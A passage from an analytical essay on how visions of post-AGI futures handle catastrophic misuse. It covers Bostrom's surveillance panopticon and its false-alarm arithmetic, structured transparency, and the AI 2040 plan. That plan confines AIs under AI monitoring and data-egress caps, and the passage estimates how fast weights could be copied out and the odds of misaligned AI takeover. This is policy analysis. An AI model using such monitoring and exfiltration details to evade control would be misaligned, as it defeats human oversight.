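The part on peace and governance does deal with security, and it is less cheerful than the rest. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance peace and democracy as he expects it to advance health, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and build a clear military lead. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until its rivals were better off giving up the contest. He also worries about propaganda and surveillance within countries.

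This plan addresses hostile governments but not terrorists or lone killers. If it worked, it would reduce the danger of war between great powers, though a rival that saw the coalition pulling ahead might be tempted to strike first. Amodei would also like dissidents everywhere to have superhumanly skilled AI advice that no dictator can block or monitor. The company providing it could still refuse to help anyone start a plague, but police in dictatorships would have one less way to notice someone who got past the refusals.

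In 2026 Amodei described his 2024 essay as a dream of a civilization that had reached adulthood, in which "the risks had been addressed". On this reading, the 2024 essay depicts life after the dangerous period that his 2026 essay covers.

The dates don't fit this division very well. In 2024 Amodei described the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In 2026 he repeated his definition of powerful AI nearly word for word, and the dangers he listed begin when that AI appears. The cures and the dangers would therefore come in the same decade, so the safeguards would have to be in place more or less on the first day for the risks to be addressed before the good part began.

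Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and he guesses that perhaps half of the resulting health benefits would reach even the poorest countries in that time. That would be a triumph against malaria, but if protection against a deliberately released plague reached people at the same speed, it would come years too late.

### Visions with no attacker in them

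In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also expects robots to build other robots and science to advance faster than anyone can now imagine. He does not mention pathogens, weapons or cyberattacks.

He does say that there are serious challenges, that "we do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally", and that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. He proposes that the industry first solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom, within "broad bounds society has to decide on". He accepts that some things "will go really wrong", but expects society to learn and adapt quickly.

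Altman's definition of alignment can be read charitably as an answer to misuse. He defines it as getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term, not just to obey its user. An AI aligned in this sense would refuse to help someone make a plague, since nearly everyone would want it to refuse. But that person could still turn to a less guarded model that is capable enough to help, and Altman's second step would make a great deal of AI capability widely available.

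Learning from mistakes is also little help against a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, because the first mistake is already a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman does say that the safety issues have to be solved, so he isn't quite claiming that things will be fine by default. But he spends two sentences on that condition and most of the essay on what follows once it is met.

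Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more explicit in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026). He says that advanced models already cause problems for cybersecurity and that "nuclear and bio risks may soon emerge". He wants an American standards body to test the most capable models for such dangers before release, and to coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Yet all of this belongs to the period before the new age. Once the technical problems are solved, Hassabis writes, the remaining questions will be economic and philosophical, such as how everyone can thrive without scarcity and what will give life meaning. He doesn't include how to keep biological weapons out of people's hands, though abundance wouldn't remove the need to keep doing so. His scheme also exempts models below the frontier, and the standards body would keep updating the benchmarks that define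 the frontier as AI improves. If the threshold rises, a model that was dangerous enough to need testing could be exempt a few years later, even though it is just as dangerous.

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), and wants to give superintelligence to everyone. The newsletter Platformer objected that he had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. Whether or not Zuckerberg is right, he makes a claim about what keeps the world safe that readers can examine.

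### In defence of leaving danger out

Authors have decent reasons to describe good futures without listing the threats to them. Amodei argues that fear isn't enough to motivate people, who also need something to fight for. Aguirre compares society to a parent. Parents protect their children by imagining everything that could go wrong, but a parent who imagined nothing else would miss the children's opportunities. The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) that averting apocalypse is not enough, and that people have to decide which transformations they want from AGI.

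The Future of Life Institute also argues that if campaigners describe a risk too vividly, people may react to the mere possibility of disaster, however improbable, and reject the technology altogether. Telling them that the risk can be reduced doesn't solve this, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need to know what they would gain by accepting it, and the institute hoped that the contest would supply some answers.

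One text also can't cover everything. Readers don't expect an essay on curing Alzheimer's to include a chapter on deterrence, and an author who discussed every threat properly would end up writing another book about threats.

These reasons justify writing about good outcomes, but they don't require an author to hide what the outcomes depend on. An author can say that the good world presupposes some way of stopping engineered pandemics, and that they don't know what it is, without taking away much hope. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he usually concentrates on risks partly because market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. If he is right, readers can do the most with the part of a depiction that explains how its world avoided disaster.

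### "Cure cancer, solve energy"

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the EA Forum, makes a similar complaint, though it favours positive visions because "not catastrophe" covers far too many possible worlds to be a useful goal. It criticises the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, the terms in which Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk usually describe success. The survey considers cured diseases and clean energy worth fighting for, but says they don't resolve the hard questions. It argues that some goods, such as status, stay scarce however rich everyone becomes, that someone will push AI beyond solving the obvious problems, and that people would still have to settle who governs.

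Destructive technology isn't on that short list, which is a little surprising, but it comes in elsewhere as an assumption. In one group of visions in the survey, abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict, because a larger share of enormous wealth isn't worth a war. The author notes that this works only if defending takes fewer resources than attacking, and if people care more about what they have than about having more than others. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even if it killed them, fits neither condition well, and a share of the wealth is of no use to them.

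In a second group of visions, communities live by their own values and everyone has a protected right to leave. That right is a good protection against a local tyrant but not against a community that releases a pathogen, because the pathogen can spread to other communities. As noted in the survey, enforcing the right against anyone would also require a powerful authority that nobody could opt out of. The same authority might also have to police laboratories, which would make it considerably more intrusive than these visions suggest.

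The survey's main criticism is that positive visions lack a theory of transition. They describe a stable destination and skip the years in which AI is improving quickly, institutions are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. Those years could bring a last contest for position before abundance arrives. The author also observes that people who fear extreme misuse tend to tolerate concentrated power, while those who fear lock-in, a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change, want power spread out. So a writer who leaves out misuse removes one of the main arguments against spreading AI as widely as possible, perhaps without noticing.

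### When an omission changes the conclusion

Some omissions are harmless. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for, and the answer would be much the same in any world that survived, however it avoided a plague.

Sometimes the benefit and the danger come from the same capability. Amodei notes that some diseases would be easier to eradicate by acting on the animals that carry them. Gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. He likes this approach because it takes one or a few centralized actions rather than a campaign to treat millions of people individually. But engineered pathogens are frightening because they too can spread by themselves after a small release. A gene drive in mosquitoes is not a weapon, and making one doesn't teach anybody to start a pandemic. Still, if biologists can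 routinely redesign living things and release them, the world needs some way to decide who may do it.

A rough calculation shows how large the omitted danger must be to cancel the benefits. Suppose new medicine saves ten million lives a year. A plague at Bostrom's threshold of devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people, as many as the medicine saves in 120 years. The medicine's benefit would therefore be cancelled if the yearly chance of such a plague rose by 1 in 120, or about 0.8 percentage points. If medicine prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, the figure would be 5 percentage points. The invented example of a million people able to attempt an attack exceeds both figures, with 0.1 catastrophes a year. A plague that killed everyone would cancel the benefit at a much lower probability, even without counting the generations who would never be born.

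An author can leave out the added danger if it is far below these levels, because the good world is still good on balance. But the author is then assuming, without giving any reason, that the danger is small.

Leaving out the dangers does the most damage when a depiction ends in advice. A reader can enjoy Altman's picture of the 2030s without asking about pathogens. But he also recommends making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone, and whether that is good advice depends largely on how many people could use it to kill and what would stop them.

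## Futures protected by surveillance

One way to stop people from using superintelligence to kill would be to watch everybody all the time, as Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" would. The name comes from an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Bostrom gave the system's parts Orwellian names to remind readers what else a government could do with it.

### The high-tech panopticon

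Everyone in this world wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who continues after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, which Bostrom says includes most indoor places and vehicles.

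The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Encryption does not hide a plotter's messages, because the cameras can see what people type and what is on their screens.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 figure assumes that prices will fall and is not an estimate of what a tag would cost now. He thinks the system could plausibly save money overall, because it might nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

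Whether surveillance would stop a particular weapon depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from permitted activities. Assembling a bomb from glass and a battery might look unlike any permitted activity, but take only minutes. A pathogen might take months to make, but the work could look like ordinary biology. Tags worn by people would not track a rogue AI, so this world would have to monitor its data centres as well.

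### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that an AI flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These invented figures are generous to the AI. It would find 990 plotters and miss 10, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a plotter. Because plotters are so rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

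Now suppose officers review every flag. They clear 99 per cent of the innocent people, but also 5 per cent of the plotters.

| Stage | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Before any screening | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| Flagged by the AI | 990 | 8 million |
| Still suspects after review | 940 | 80,000 |

The review reduces the number of innocent suspects for each real plotter from about 8,000, with the AI alone, to 85. Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and 85 is within that limit. The review still leaves 80,000 innocent suspects, though inspectors could presumably clear many of them by visiting.

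But the officers never see the 10 plotters the AI missed, and they let another 50 go. If one attempt in ten succeeds, as in the earlier example of a million people, those 60 plotters would cause six catastrophes. For a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom wants safeguards with "virtually perfect reliability". Further review of the flags can only spare more innocent people, not catch anyone the AI overlooked.

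The officers may also make the same mistakes as the AI, since they watch the same footage. If Bruce Ivins did prepare the 2001 anthrax attacks, his preparations might have looked on camera like his ordinary biodefence work.

Constant monitoring gives the system more chances to detect a plotter who takes months to prepare. This helps if the plotter has escaped detection by luck, but not much if they have good cover. Monitoring every day also produces more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags a random 0.1 per cent of people each day, it will flag about three in ten people at least once within a year.

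Staffing might be manageable. If each flag took ten minutes to review, 8 million flags a day would require about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Bostrom suggests in a note that ordinary citizens could do some of this work. A hundred people chosen at random would watch an anonymised clip, and if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating, the clip would go to the authorities. If every flag were handled this way, everyone on Earth would have to watch a clip about once every ten days.

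Surveillance systems already produce more warnings than people read. In the podcast *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie discusses FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year. Its staff read almost none of them. AI could now read them all cheaply, but this wouldn't make a weak report better evidence.

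Bostrom also mentions a smaller version, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would spare nearly everyone from wearing one and cost far less. But somebody would have to identify those individuals without data from the tags, and might never identify a careful attacker with a clean record.

### AI that reads everything and reports little

A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything else inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. In a talk on surveillance, Garfinkel (2018) points out that a sniffer dog avoids this choice. The officer learns only whether the dog barked, and the owner can hear it too. Garfinkel suggests that software could do the dog's job in much larger searches.

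Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who has held up three banks. Police might look for a phone that was near all three, which would traditionally mean collecting the records of tens of thousands of people. With secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method for analysing data without revealing it, they can get only the names that appear in all three sets of records. Garfinkel believes Estonia's government has used a similar method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

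He and others developed this into a general theory. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, say that a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. They describe five components, using a letter as an illustration:

- **Input privacy:** the envelope stops the postal service from reading the letter.
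- **Output privacy:** the recipient can't work out anything that the writer meant to leave out.
- **Input verification:** a signature shows who wrote it.
- **Output verification:** an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it.
- **Flow governance:** the letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination. More generally, this component settles who can change the rules.

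The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed the name, applies the idea to hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). AI systems inside a secure boundary would read a wide range of information and follow any clue, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does, and several parties would have to agree to sensitive steps. Drexler acknowledges that a large system would be complex, have more ways to fail and need to earn people's trust.

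This would make surveillance much less intrusive for most innocent people, but it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. If 8 billion bags go past a dog that wrongly barks at one in a thousand, officers will still open 8 million harmless bags. Limiting the number of questions also reduces the protection. If investigators could look into only 80,000 of the 8 million flags and chose them at random, they would find about 10 of the 990 plotters. To find more, they would need the AI to rank the flags well.

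The search for the bank robber is also easier because the police can specify exactly what counts as a match. Nobody can do that for planning a plague, so the AI would have to use its judgement. Garfinkel argues that people can at least measure the accuracy of software, which is hard to do for individual police officers. People could count the AI's false alarms, but there have been too few attacks of this kind to measure how many plotters it would miss, which matters more when the threat is a pathogen.

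### Mutual transparency and choke points

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the scientist and novelist David Brin accepted that cameras would spread and argued that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that this ignores differences in power. In his example, a police officer who sees your identity papers gains power over you, but you gain much less by seeing the officer's.

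A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics also recommends recording the police, recording oneself and pushing for freedom of information. Its reasoning is that a government that can see everything has little need for secrets. In its extreme example, the plans for the atomic bomb could be public if someone watched every person and every gram of uranium.

Mutual transparency seems a better defence against corrupt officials than against plagues, because anyone who could watch a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens could also learn from it. It might work for uranium, which is scarce, but it would be disastrous for "easy nukes", which people could build from common materials if they knew how.

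A third approach is to monitor only the steps an attacker cannot avoid. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

Choke points greatly reduce the number of false alarms, because most people never pass through them. The AI in the example would wrongly flag only 180 of the roughly 180,000 people who regularly publish on genetic techniques, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But choke points are useless against a weapon made from things people already have at home. Bostrom also notes that rules on access to dangerous biological materials differ between countries, so an attacker can look for the country with the weakest rules.

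AI companies could also help catch misuse, because they can monitor what people ask their models to do. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto discusses proposals that would make companies watch for misuse and report it. Such requirements could conflict with the Fourth Amendment in the United States, since people may reasonably expect to use AI without the government watching. Monitoring would also miss anyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

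### Who controls the cameras

Even if this technology is too inaccurate for finding plotters, it could work very well for a dictator looking for political opponents, because opponents are far more common. Suppose a tenth of the world's people oppose its government, and an AI can recognise them with the same accuracy as in the earlier example. It would correctly flag 792 million opponents and wrongly flag about 7 million other people. More than 99 per cent of those flagged would be real opponents, compared with only about one in 8,000 real plotters among those flagged in the earlier example.

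Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. He fears it might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so explicitly, and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. He regards domestic mass surveillance with AI as entirely illegitimate, even in a democracy. He also warns that an overreaction to AI-driven bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

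Such a state might last much longer than past dictatorships. On Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had fallen quickly because of something inherent in them or by luck. Soviet killing declined sharply after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan concluded that succession is the weak point. A regime needs successors who still believe in it, but if it shuts them off from freer countries, it falls dangerously far behind. He therefore thought the main dangers were movement towards world government and technology that solves the succession problem.

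A ruler could use Bostrom's panopticon to check the loyalty of every possible successor. The panopticon would have to cover the whole world, because a single unmonitored country could be the source of a plague. Bostrom says that a state which refused to take part, even to protect its citizens' privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Once every state joined, there would be no freer country left for anyone to learn from or flee to. Autonomous weapons would remove another check on the ruler's power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that they could put an entire army in one person's hands.

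In Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. But he thought exaggerated fears of doomsday could provide the excuse for such a government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

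Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) counts against Bostrom's suggestion that secure and wealthy rulers would have less reason to kill their subjects. Caplan writes that governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small part of the brutality to keep power. He writes that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with that aim wouldn't stop just because the regime was secure.

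A government might build surveillance cameras and promise to switch them on only in an emergency. Bostrom considers this option because there might be no time to build them once a threat appeared. He admits that it would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever came to power next, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

The emergency would also have no obvious end. The philosopher Huemer (2020) argues that if technology keeps making people more powerful, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. If he is right, the case for the cameras would grow stronger over time, and no government could ever safely take them down.

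So the choice depends heavily on how likely a Type-1 vulnerability is. If one release could kill billions and nothing else could prevent it, even a considerable risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. If no such weapon ever appears, the world would have taken that risk and gained only a lower crime rate. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), Catherine Brewer concludes that, as things stand, worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea. That seems right for now, though the publication of a recipe for a plague would immediately change the balance of costs and benefits.

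### Would limits on use hold?

Defenders of surveillance can reply that its designers could build limits into it. Bostrom suggests that the system should operate only with permission from several independent parties. Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Past systems mostly had little outside oversight and served the regime, so he thinks there is plenty of room to design better ones.

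Cryptography can make a rule very hard to break, but it can't guarantee that the rule is a good one. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that one must always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. If the AI reports only "defined threats", then whoever writes the definition controls the system. A government could add protest organisers to the list without breaking any encryption. Requiring several parties to agree helps only while they stay independent, and a government that can replace judges or pressure companies might end up holding all the keys.

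Data collected for one purpose can be used for others, and the people who collected it don't necessarily decide what others search for. The FinCEN database is an example. Banks report suspicious transactions mainly to help the government catch financial criminals, but McKenzie writes that agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, run about a million queries a year on the same data. Some of those queries may well concern money laundering, which ICE also investigates.

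AI also makes old data more useful. In 2018, Garfinkel described cameras in some Chinese provinces that recognised jaywalkers and fined them automatically. Amodei (2026) says China's government has used AI-based surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. He also thinks the US constitution would probably allow the government to record all conversations in public places. Sorting through that many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them and infer the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), from the University of Oxford, surveys how governments use AI to watch their citizens and finds the practice even in states usually considered liberal democracies.

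A dispute in early 2026 tested whether an AI supplier could limit surveillance by contract. Anthropic wanted specific restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on a standard of "all lawful purposes", according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). When they couldn't agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

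The word "lawful" would have ruled out little. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that few American laws limit what the government can do with AI. A senior official complained that Anthropic's restrictions contained a considerable grey area. Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that this could mean either that AI has made surveillance impossible to define or that officials wanted to conduct it and preferred not to say so.

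OpenAI, meanwhile, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance. So the principle may have survived, at least in writing. But the government could punish a supplier for insisting on its own terms, and a limit built into software would depend on the same disputed definition. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in a June 2026 statement that the Pentagon was deploying AI without the rigorous testing seen under earlier administrations. If so, the careful engineering that Drexler and Nielsen hope for is some way off.

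### Depictions that depend on watching

Some writers openly welcome pervasive monitoring. An essay in Gizmodo Australia imagines a total-surveillance world in which victims of abuse could later use the recordings as proof. Police would no longer need to search or detain people on suspicion alone, because the recordings would usually show who was guilty. The essay makes a fair case that such a world could be better for people whom the powerful now mistreat in private. Its argument works best for crimes where a victim survives to complain and a court can hear the case, which might not be true after a plague.

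Other depictions seem to need monitoring but don't mention it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wants people to be free to use superintelligence within "broad bounds". Someone would have to notice when a user crossed those bounds, and to prevent a pandemic, they would have to notice before the user could cause one. In the Bristol team's contest entry, the public consults large, regulated AGIs only in particular settings, so someone would have to check that nobody has built one elsewhere.

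In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen imagines "a loving plurality of posthumanities", with new kinds of minds spreading through space. He accepts that some research has to be suppressed, so somebody would presumably have to know what every laboratory was doing, including those run by minds much cleverer than the inspectors. In describing this future, he doesn't say who would do the inspecting, though he concedes that the description includes little about social organisation.

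Banks's Culture comes closer to Bostrom's smaller version. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a person who commits murder gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them to make sure they never do it again. No one else is followed. This is a humane response to murder, but the drone arrives only after the first killing, which would be too late if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions.

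## Futures that keep dangerous AI in few hands

Surveillance has to cover everyone because anyone might be dangerous. It could cover far fewer people if only a handful of organisations held AI strong enough to help someone start a plague. The public might still use that AI, but only through its owners, who could refuse dangerous requests. This protection lasts as long as outsiders can't build or steal such a system and the owners don't misuse it.

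In the Bristol team's contest entry, high cost keeps AGI scarce. In other depictions, governments have to create the scarcity.

### The nuclear precedent

Plans to keep dangerous AI in few hands usually follow the example of efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies this approach mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and check that exported chips stay with the approved buyer. Developers would guard model weights against hackers and disloyal staff. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, except from users such as biologists whose identity and work they had checked.

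Chips resemble uranium fairly well, because few factories can make them and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Weights don't resemble uranium, because someone who steals them can make as many copies as their computers can run, while stolen uranium can't be copied. The cost of training a given AI also keeps falling, whereas uranium has not become vastly easier to enrich.

### AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed depiction of controlled scarcity. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through its 90 pages year by year.

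In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028. The following year the president proposes to end the race to superintelligence, and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it won. Neither government trusts the other, so each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, and within a year the inspectors have accounted for every company that owns more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip). About 1 per cent of the chips sold remain untraced, largely because of smuggling. Satellite images reveal half of these, and the governments offer money and amnesty for the rest.

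All new training stops during that first year, though companies can go on running the models they have. Most other countries join the agreement, which becomes the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios, in its *First look* at the plan, that this meant "everything but the model weights".
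- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- **Keep progress reversible.** Improvement comes mainly from bigger data centres, which people can switch off, and less from new algorithms, which nobody can take back once they are public.

In AI 2040, many companies own AI and almost anyone can use it, so it isn't in few hands in the ordinary sense. Only access to the weights is limited, because they never leave guarded sites.

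The penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within the other's reach. If the deal collapses, each government can move to seize its rival's centres, and the owner would presumably destroy the chips first. The authors hope that losing hardware on foreign soil would be less likely to start a war than missiles landing outside Washington.

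By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops there. It spends the next five years on alignment research, most of it done by the AIs themselves. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, describes their confinement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the confined AIs do, and guards search visitors for USB drives. Data leaves the buildings so slowly that copying the weights out would take decades.

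The last claim depends on the size of the model. The plan's designers suggest limiting the information leaving the research sites to about one megabyte per second, or roughly 32 terabytes a year. If Alexander has that limit in mind, "decades" implies weights of more than 600 terabytes. A ten-terabyte model could be copied out in about four months if nobody noticed.

In 2040, regulators conclude that the AIs are trustworthy and gradually let development resume. Institutions hand over more and more to them, until people can no longer shut everything down if they want to. Alexander explains that aligned AIs would have the final say over things like nuclear missiles, so that no leader could launch them in a coup. Elected and other human leaders would continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. The authors moved the distant future into an epilogue because they worried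 that discussing which kind of auction should allocate the galaxies would put officials off.

In AI 2040, dangerous AI therefore has to stay in few hands for only about a decade. After that, safety depends on the AIs to which people have handed control.

### Pathogens and cyberattacks

The plan is much less detailed about terrorists. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranks misuse by weak actors last among five problems that superintelligence raises, and says his answer to it is perhaps the least satisfying. He thinks the problem is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage.

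Kokotajlo's answer combines models that refuse dangerous requests with heavy spending on defences. Because the weights stay secret, terrorists can use the models but can't retrain them to stop refusing. The plan also requires companies to log what their AIs do in dangerous fields, including research relevant to engineered pandemics. Alexander adds that countries confine AI-driven industry to zones that all parties monitor, so that nobody can turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a bioweapon or mirror life. Kokotajlo's answer covers cyberattacks only as part of the general strengthening of defences.

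This future relies heavily on AIs refusing dangerous requests. By 2035 dozens of companies offer the public an AI as good as the best virologist alive, and a would-be attacker needs only one of them to have a weak safeguard. Logs would help investigators, but only in time if someone read them quickly enough.

Kokotajlo has also told a critic that the plan would "still work OK" without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. That may be true of the dangers he ranks higher, such as AIs escaping control or a few people seizing power, but it is hard to reconcile with his answer on terrorism, which depends on keeping the weights secret.

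### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plan with the alternatives. Hamamoto reports his median estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
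| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Takeover here means that misaligned AIs seize control. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than the others in the table. All five authors consider the race the most likely outcome.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even under Plan A the chance of total catastrophe was "something like 15%", and compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That figure is oddly low, because the plan's authors individually put the chance of AI takeover under it at between 19 and 30 per cent, and total catastrophe should be at least as likely as takeover unless he meant something worse by it. He was speaking loosely and said that people's answers differ. Greenblatt (2025), another Plan A author, had earlier put the risk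 of takeover at only 7 per cent for a similar plan with ten years of international cooperation. These numbers are only informed guesses, but they all describe the risk after the world has agreed to an extraordinary treaty and kept it.

### Would the deal hold?

Kokotajlo says the authors worry most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Keeping dangerous AI in few hands doesn't protect against that, because the mistake would happen inside the supervised sites. Outside critics have focused on the treaty.

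The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan specifies how governments would inspect and destroy each other's data centres but hardly covers how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe and American ones don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic points out that states normally sign treaties to replace such bargaining and threats with a procedure.

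The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a related weakness. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts will probably disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, so neither government can be sure what would make the other press the button. A country whose economy relied less on AI might press it to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better decision procedure, but that inspection and deterrence would improve on the present even without one.

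Governments might also be too reluctant to retaliate. A government that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, and the loss grows as the economy comes to depend on AI. Kokotajlo accepts that if a new American president resumed the race with a fairly convincing safety case, other countries might simply hope for the best. According to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the researcher Tom Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to AI research if the rules broke down. Limiting the number of chips would leave fewer to divert and be easier to enforce, but would also sacrifice much of the growth that is supposed to make the deal attractive.

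Arms control treaties offer limited encouragement. Alexander notes that the START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before breaking down in 2023 and expiring in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He concludes that the world should get what it wants from the agreement within a decade or two.

The critic's other main objection is that scarcity brings surveillance back. If everyone uses AI to work, study and campaign, governments that can inspect AI use can inspect nearly everything. The plan promises some private use, in which companies keep no record of what people ask. But according to the critic, it caps fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a millionth of the 100 billion for use without that promise. A government could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal. Kokotajlo answered that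 surveillance would be worse under the rival plans, and that this one could work with a much larger private share.

Some people would rather stop AI development than slow it down. AI 2040 includes a Plan S, in which governments halt frontier development indefinitely, and says it might be better than the paper's own Plan A. It still favors Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. A halt would also make cheating more rewarding, because a secret project with 100,000 chips might overpower a world with no supervised AI but would matter little in a world full of it.

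### Why scarcity decays

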